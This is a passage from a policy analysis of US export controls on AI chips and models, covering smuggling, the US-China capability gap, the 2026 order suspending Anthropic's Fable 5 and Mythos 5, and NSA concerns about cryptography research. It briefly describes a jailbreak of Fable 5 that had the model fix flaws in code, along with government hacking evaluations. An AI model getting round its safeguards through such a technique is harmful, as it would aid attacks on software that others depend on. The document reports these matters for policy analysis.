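- Chip designers from restricted countries have fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their advanced chips are not for data centres. In 2024 researchers had found silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, apparently ordered through another Chinese company.
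- BIS formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the Commerce Department to issue it, according to BIS (2026). BIS normally drafts its own rules, and the change reflects a dispute within the administration over how firmly Commerce had enforced the old rules.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

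Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 B200s and rent 512 of them to a Singapore firm whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The exporter, probably Nvidia or the company that builds the servers, applies for the licence. If the servers come from a factory in Taiwan, the company shipping them applies. The Singapore firm files nothing, but the exporter needs the Malaysian company's customer list to complete the application.

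The exporter and BIS would then go through these questions:

1. Do the rules cover the chip? The B200 is well above the threshold.
2. Is the destination on the list? Malaysia is, so the sale needs a licence whoever the final customers are.
3. Is the operator or its parent American? It isn't, so the exemption does not apply.
4. Where is the customer's ultimate parent? It is in China, so the remote-computing test applies even though the customer is registered in Singapore.
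5. How much computing power will the customer get? The 512 chips have a combined TPP of about 18 million, which is over the limit.
6. What will the customer use it for? If it is anything other than a commercial recommender system, the sale also needs a licence because of the customer.

BIS reviews applications under the remote-computing test case by case, so it may approve this one, reject it or attach conditions. Small changes to the facts alter which licences the sale requires:

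| Change to the case | Licence because of Malaysia? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The customer rents 256 chips | Yes | No, unless linked sites take the total over the limit |
| The operator's parent is American | No, but the exporter must report the sale | Yes |
| The customer only runs recommendations for an online shop | Yes | No |
| The customer arrives a year after the chips | Yes, at the time of sale | Yes, and the operator must apply |

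The rule is probably weakest in the case shown in the last row. The exporter has already been paid and may know nothing about the new customer, so BIS depends on the operator to report that its own business now needs a licence. An operator that stays silent risks losing access to future chips, but one that already has all the chips it needs may accept that risk.

Other violations could go unnoticed. The Shenzhen parent could rent through a reseller with no visible link to it. The rule covers indirect access, but an exporter usually has only company records and the customer's own statements to check. The parent could also rent 300 chips from each of several unconnected operators, keeping each rental below the limit. A customer that claimed the recommender exemption could train a language model on the same chips, and a cloud operator does not normally look at what its customers are computing.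 The servers could also be stolen or diverted. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips. Tracking would help against theft and diversion, but not against a customer that hides its identity.

BIS could reduce some of these risks by requiring the operator, as a condition of its licence, to keep records of each customer's chip-hours, name the owners behind any reseller and allow unannounced inspections. Malaysia's government would have to agree to the inspections.

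### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm only a small part of this. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

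A much larger case, still under investigation, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Most of that money could have paid for chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers lawfully, so the total does not measure smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with all export controls. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia.

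The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement works. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, the department inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation. By November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, although the Treasury Secretary said four agencies had wanted it there. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a confrontation with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

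### How much computing power China has

Chinese chips are quickly replacing Nvidia's in China. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the same data, gives consistent shipment counts of 678,000 chips for Nvidia, down 44 percent in a year, and 572,000 for Huawei, up 86 percent.

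Unit share is a poor guide to computing power because chips differ so much in performance. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H200s, they would have nearly seven times the TPP of the same number of H20s. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models in China, even though domestic chips have passed half the market. This may be because training requires fast links and dependable software as well as computing power.

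Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their performance. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict its main ways of expanding production.

This is some of the best evidence that the controls have an effect, because the mechanism is known. TSMC made Huawei's advanced chips until an American rule stopped it in 2020. Huawei now depends on Chinese factories that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and the 2024 rule limits its supply of foreign memory. Without these restrictions, Huawei would probably be making more and better chips. But the factor of 25 does not measure the controls' effect, since Nvidia was well ahead before they began.

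The market shares are much weaker evidence about cause. American restrictions reduced what Nvidia could sell, but the Chinese government has also pressed companies to buy domestic chips, and Huawei's products have improved. Any of these would raise Huawei's share.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American testing centre, then called CAISI, examined Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI released it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and uses two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. In the second, the model must take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly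 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete takeovers of the network in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

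The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3's overall rating is based on ExploitBench alone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) also stress these limits in *Sovereign by necessity?*, and consider the gap real but narrowing. A lead in hacking may not extend to other work. K3 had rivalled Claude Fable 5 on several general benchmarks, and in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) cites analysts who thought it could narrow the American lead to "weeks". Distillation may explain the difference, since a laboratory can't easily copy hacking skills from public models that refuse to demonstrate them.

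AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in months, which is easier to use than a difference in scores. It matches each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for the later GLM-5.3, using a different index.

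The American lead has stayed about the same since July, while the models have become much more dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's newest models completed it without any attack route planted for them. Counting unreleased internal models would probably make the American lead longer.

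The short lag alone does not show that the controls have failed, because Chinese laboratories might be even closer without them. The conversion used earlier for stolen techniques gives a rough estimate of how far a shortage of compute would set a laboratory back. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every four to eight months, a laboratory with a tenth of its competitor's compute and no offsetting advantage would be 13 to 27 months behind. The measured lag is much shorter, so the best Chinese laboratories must have more than a tenth of their competitors' compute, use it more efficiently, or copy some of what they need.

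Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes China's progress partly to smuggled chips, rented chips and American model outputs, all of which are plausible factors. If he is right, China's short lag behind the United States is evidence of gaps in the controls, and we can infer little from it about what well-enforced controls would do. But the lag could equally reflect good Chinese engineering, which enforcement would not change.

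The November rule might help distinguish between these explanations. If rented chips have been important, Chinese laboratories should release fewer or weaker new models once existing contracts need licences in February 2027. Any effect would take months to appear, because models already in training would still come out. It would also be hard to interpret, because American laboratories are cutting off distillation at the same time.

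Chip restrictions may also limit how much AI a country can run more than they limit the quality of its best model. A country short of chips can concentrate them on one impressive model and still lack enough to serve hundreds of millions of users, or to run as many hacking agents and automated researchers as its rival. There is much less public evidence on how much AI countries can run than on benchmark scores.

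### Commercial motives and security arguments

Chip companies lose sales when the government restricts exports. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, told BIS that the diffusion rule was "poorly calibrated" and covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. Nvidia also strongly opposed the rule. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, called the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, "key drivers" of the argument that selling chips to China was good strategy.

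The industry's complaint about calibration has merit. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary products every year, and a worldwide licence requirement takes up officials' time with harmless buyers. The remote-computing part of the November rule largely avoids the problem because it depends on both the customer and the amount of computing, but the licence requirement for the five countries applies even to small purchases.

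Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, and that a ban gives Huawei their business. The IDC figures partly support this. By AdValorem's numbers, Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips in China than a year earlier, while sales of the category that includes nearly all the main Chinese designs rose by about 450,000. But the argument assumes that Huawei's output depends on demand. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, as its production limits suggest, more Nvidia sales would add to China's computing power but take little business from Huawei. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame those limits, because a ban would then cost American companies sales without denying China much.

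Anthropic has campaigned more openly for tighter controls than any other laboratory. It supported the diffusion rule in 2025 and opposed the H200 sales, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, since Chinese models compete with its own at much lower prices. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fewer exports could also leave more chips for American laboratories.

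There is a security case for tight controls whatever Anthropic's motives. After a new model appears, defenders currently have four to seven months to fix the flaws it can find before an equally capable model is free to download. Reducing the number of chips in China could lengthen that period and limit how many copies of a model Chinese intelligence services can run. The case is weaker if Chinese laboratories would have caught up anyway through better algorithms. It also does not justify every restriction, since stopping a Malaysian hospital from buying a few dozen chips, for example, would do almost nothing to delay Moonshot.

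American cloud companies are exempt in the five countries, so they can get chips there more easily than local competitors can. The exemption makes sense for security because American courts can punish an American parent company. But officials can't tell from the parent's nationality who is renting the chips, so they should check these companies' customers as carefully as anyone else's.

The government's 25 percent share of H200 revenue gives it a financial reason to approve sales, and a president preparing for a summit may want to offer licences or threaten to withhold them. An official reviewing an application can set these interests aside by estimating how much computing power the sale would add in China and how many months Huawei would need to supply the same amount.

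## Restricting access to finished models and research findings

Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they don't stop anyone abroad from using a finished American model over the internet. In June 2026 the US government applied export-control law to finished models for the first time, and two of Anthropic's were unavailable for more than two weeks. Late in the year the NSA reportedly asked two laboratories to pause a line of research, which raises similar questions about restricting research findings.

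### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their own and other critical software.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

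Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's payment card and internet address suggest where they are but don't show their citizenship, and many requests come through other companies' software from people Anthropic never deals with. Within hours it had turned both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

Officials and their allies disclosed the government's reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP,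 *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

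Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order could not have denied China anything in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a test on easy flaws can't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder ones under the same trick. Anthropic says the trick unlocked none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos apart. At the time of the order, the government had given the company only spoken evidence.

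On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and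 staff and compute for joint research.

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the restrictions to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer therefore can't tell from the case whether improving its classifier or its relationship with the Commerce Department would help get similar restrictions lifted.

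### A confidential letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before writing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

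Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications. An "is informed" letter can therefore restrict a product used by hundreds of millions of people with less review than an application to sell one batch of chips gets.

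Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the law firm knows of no earlier case of the government using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

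Commerce could answer that a narrower order would have failed. Chinese developers already open accounts under false details, so a ban on Chinese military users would mostly stop those who identified themselves truthfully. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers' identities, but a weak one for barring an identified engineer at a British bank.

The 2018 act also sets out a process for controlling emerging technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contained 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

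### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Even a correct procedure would not have been enough unless using the models counted as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might try to control:

| Target of the control | Does export law cover it? | People it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff with access to them, but no ordinary customers |
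| Particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Arguably, if the information is necessary for a controlled item | Foreign users who receive those answers |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's order covered any use, which is where the law is least clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as either the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, known as a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card could have used Fable 5 lawfully, while a colleague on a work visa could not. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* says a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals the technology or source code, or when someone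 passes it on in speech or writing.

If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 why a web form rejects certain dates, the model runs in a data centre and returns corrected code. The programmer does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology.

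Commerce's best argument is that if distillation can transfer a model's abilities through enough of its answers, then selling those answers gradually hands over the technology. Anthropic would find this hard to dismiss, having itself complained about distillation by Chinese laboratories.

But BIS's own rules and past decisions weaken the argument. When it revised its definitions in 2016, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Under the advisory opinions that made it lawful to rent out chips remotely, customers who use software over a network without receiving the technology or source code are not receiving an export either. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power. BIS left the advisory opinions in place even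 in its November rule on rented chips.

The treatment of compiled software is another problem for Commerce. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, much as a distiller can partly reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers. Yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. This comparison helps only users in the country, because sending a compiled program abroad is an ordinary export. The cloud opinions matter more for the programmer in Toronto.

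The distillation argument is also a poor fit for the ban. It would apply equally to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the argument supports limiting bulk use better than it supports banning even a single question.

The regulations also exempt software that its owner has made widely available. Commerce can treat use of Fable 5 as an export only if using the model amounts to receiving it. But in that case, Anthropic had arguably already published the model, which would make it exempt.

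Controlling particular answers would be easier to defend. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might count as technology even when a model writes them. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act and that AI outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

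Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, so no court has decided whether using a model is an export. Another challenge could also end without a ruling, because the government can withdraw an order before a judge rules on it. The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they judged the evidence badly.

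Some critics believe the government singled Anthropic out. The digital-rights group EFF connects the order to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government lifted the order within three weeks and, during that time, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The public evidence isn't enough to establish the government's motive. A written standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to test.

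The order still influences developers, who have to consider what happened to Anthropic when deciding whether to join Trump's voluntary process for early government access. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process.

### The control on weights that never took effect

BIS already had a plan for controlling model weights, which fit export law much better than access does. Its diffusion rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091, according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs*. The entry excluded open-weight models and covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

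The Trump administration abandoned the rule shortly before 15 May 2025, the deadline for companies to comply. The control on weights was therefore never enforced, and there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

The control-list entry would have applied mainly to transfers that companies chose to make, such as installing a model in a Gulf data centre or sharing it with a foreign partner. It would not have directly prevented theft, but a copy that a company places abroad can make theft easier. Without the entry, the control list does not require a laboratory to get permission before making such a copy, although the rules on embargoed countries and dangerous end uses still apply.

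A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about an eighth as many operations, well below the threshold. BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly or define it by what a model can do.

Treating access to weights as a deemed export can also shut out engineers who build and repair safeguards, many of whom are foreign nationals. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models for two weeks, just when the company needed to fix Fable 5. A future control could let vetted employees keep working, as Lutnick eventually did for Mythos 5.

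### Allies and guaranteed access

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, and as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, their contracts gave them no remedy. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models at the time. The exemptions of 26 June went to American institutions, so foreign organisations that had used Mythos to defend their networks waited longer than American ones to regain access. Semafor reports that Washington was worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

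Even a short interruption can hurt defenders. They have four to seven months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, so losing 18 days takes away between a twelfth and a seventh of that time.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it applied to all foreigners and may have reflected a genuine security concern. This seems right about the intention. But a hospital or bank that loses a tool overnight has the same problem whatever the reason, so foreign governments have to plan for what Washington is able to do.

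One response is to build models at home. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that British companies, including BAE Systems, have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed new support for European AI. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can keep up, because the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power. Countries could also rely more on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Many of the best are Chinese, so an American order that makes American models less dependable may help the Chinese companies it is supposed to hold back.

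Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate guarantees of access as part of a broader strategy. A useful guarantee might name the organisations it covers, such as power companies and national cyber agencies, and promise them notice before they lose access. During an emergency, they could keep their access under extra monitoring while officials investigated. Anthropic's contracts don't override a US government order, so the government would have to be a party to the guarantee.

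The main objection is that an ally may be less strict than Washington about who counts as a trustworthy partner. The guarantee could require checks on staff and suppliers in return. It also needs an exception for a flaw that makes any continued use dangerous, but the United States would have to apply it to American users as well.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used AI systems to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secret and authentic. The American government became concerned about these findings in late 2026. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research,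 NYT reports* (2026).

The companies had told the government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

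The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The NSA's concern is reasonable because nobody can withdraw an attack once it is published, whereas Anthropic can switch a model off and on again. Intelligence services also store encrypted traffic that they can't yet read, and a new method might let them decrypt years of it at once. A small team could assess how serious a weakness is before many people learn of it.

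Whether pausing the research helps depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. If rival laboratories are only months behind, a pause delays the discovery by only months, while replacing an encryption method in banks, phones and government systems usually takes years. A pause also delays finding out which systems need replacing. It therefore seems better to continue the research and restrict the details of an attack while repairs are under way.

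The NSA is also an awkward choice to control this work alone, because it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Its hackers may want to use a flaw that defenders want to repair. No public evidence shows that this conflict motivated the request, but it is a good reason to involve someone without it in deciding when to tell the affected companies about a flaw.

### The encryption cases of the 1990s

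Until 1996 the US State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995.

A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and the judge found the new rules unconstitutional too. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had unlimited discretion over scientific expression, faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

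The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's challenge in 2003.

Two other cases went differently. The government let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington sided with the government. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

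The Supreme Court never ruled on the free speech question in these cases, and the most sweeping opinion has no force as precedent, so the victory for free speech was less complete than people often remember. The government gave way partly because foreign companies sold strong encryption and American ones were losing business. Its controls had become hard to justify once buyers could get the same thing elsewhere, which was also Anthropic's complaint about Fable 5.

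The cases are more relevant to findings than to access. A researcher who explains a weakness in an encryption method is doing much the same thing Bernstein wanted to do. A customer who asks a model to repair a web form is using a service, and a court might see little speech by Anthropic in the answer. But the NSA reportedly made a request, and if a company agrees voluntarily, a court has nothing to review. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, but a request can be hard to distinguish from coercion when the agency making it also influences the company's contracts and releases.

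The encryption rules also show that BIS can write special definitions when ordinary ones don't fit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has a separate definition of export for encryption software, covering source and object code. BIS could have proposed a separate definition for AI models and taken public comments, although it might still have needed Congress to give it power over their remote use.

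### What a workable procedure would need

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, but it disagrees with the government about how officials should use that power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders.

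They would first need a published threshold. It could draw on the four questions Anthropic has proposed for judging a jailbreak: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first two. The government can publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret. Officials and outside experts would have to set the scores that trigger action, because a company should not write the final standard for its own products.

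Someone other than the official who signs the order should then assess the model. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's testing centre does this work, and its researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. The centre is the obvious choice, but it would need more money and staff, and protection from pressure by the White House and the companies. It should test comparable models at the same time, because restricting one model does little if competing models have the same capabilities.

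A procedure could work like this:

1. The reviewing body gives the developer a written description of the problem, with classified details for cleared staff, and a few days to respond.
2. If the problem meets the threshold, BIS chooses the narrowest remedy that deals with it. It might require a new classifier, block hacking requests, or limit the model to verified customers before it considers a complete suspension.
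3. In an emergency BIS can act at once, but the order expires after perhaps two weeks unless officials renew it with written reasons.
4. The developer, and customers who suffer serious harm, can appeal to officials who did not make the decision and then to a court, which can examine secret evidence in private.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also sees a lack of standard evaluations and proportionate remedies. In June, a limited remedy was available from the start. Anthropic could have sent more hacking requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on the flaw, and it ended up doing something very similar.

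Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. A confidential letter takes hours, and giving a few days' notice could be disastrous if attackers were already using a jailbreak against power stations. The emergency power is meant for that case. Officials could call every case an emergency, so the order should expire automatically, and Congress would have to give courts a clearer right to review it.

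Research findings need a somewhat different procedure, because an appeal does little good after publication and a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. The reviewing body could let researchers continue their work but delay publication of the details of an attack for a fixed period, while sharing them with the people who maintain the affected systems. If the NSA wanted a longer delay, it would have to justify the extension to a body that includes people responsible for the repairs.

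## Deciding whether security is a reason for public control

Licences, tests and export orders leave companies to build frontier models and guard them. Some people think national security requires the government to take charge of both. Their argument goes like this:

1. Frontier models will decide which countries are powerful.
2. Rival states will therefore try to take them.
3. Companies have neither the incentive nor the means to stop a rival state.
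4. The government has both.
5. So the government should control the development of frontier models.

### Aschenbrenner's essays and their successors

The best-known version comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. He gave several reasons for government involvement, including the need for a proper chain of command over a military technology, but thought security was enough on its own. He argued that if China could copy the model's weights as soon as training ended, the United States would lose its lead and American safety precautions would no longer matter.

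Aschenbrenner expected government control to look something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. He did not think it had to mean nationalisation. In his account, the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He described his main claim as a forecast that officials will take control. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that they should, so the case for public control has to rest on his reasons.

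Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or gained support, or were on course. The political ones mostly had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in funding, and the government had loosened export controls. Weeks later, the government made Anthropic suspend two models and gave the NSA a role in deciding which systems need early review. Those steps gave the government more control over releases but did not create a joint project. Aschenbrenner also invests in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out, so he has a financial interest in the technology seeming important.

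In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Others who make the security argument want less. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold compares frontier laboratories to private nuclear facilities. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposes security clearances for staff, government audits of data centres, and a classification system that treats the riskiest models as state secrets. But he writes that a full Manhattan-style programme "may not be necessary". He accepts that companies can't protect these models alone but doesn't conclude that the state has to direct their development.

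### How much depends on frontier models

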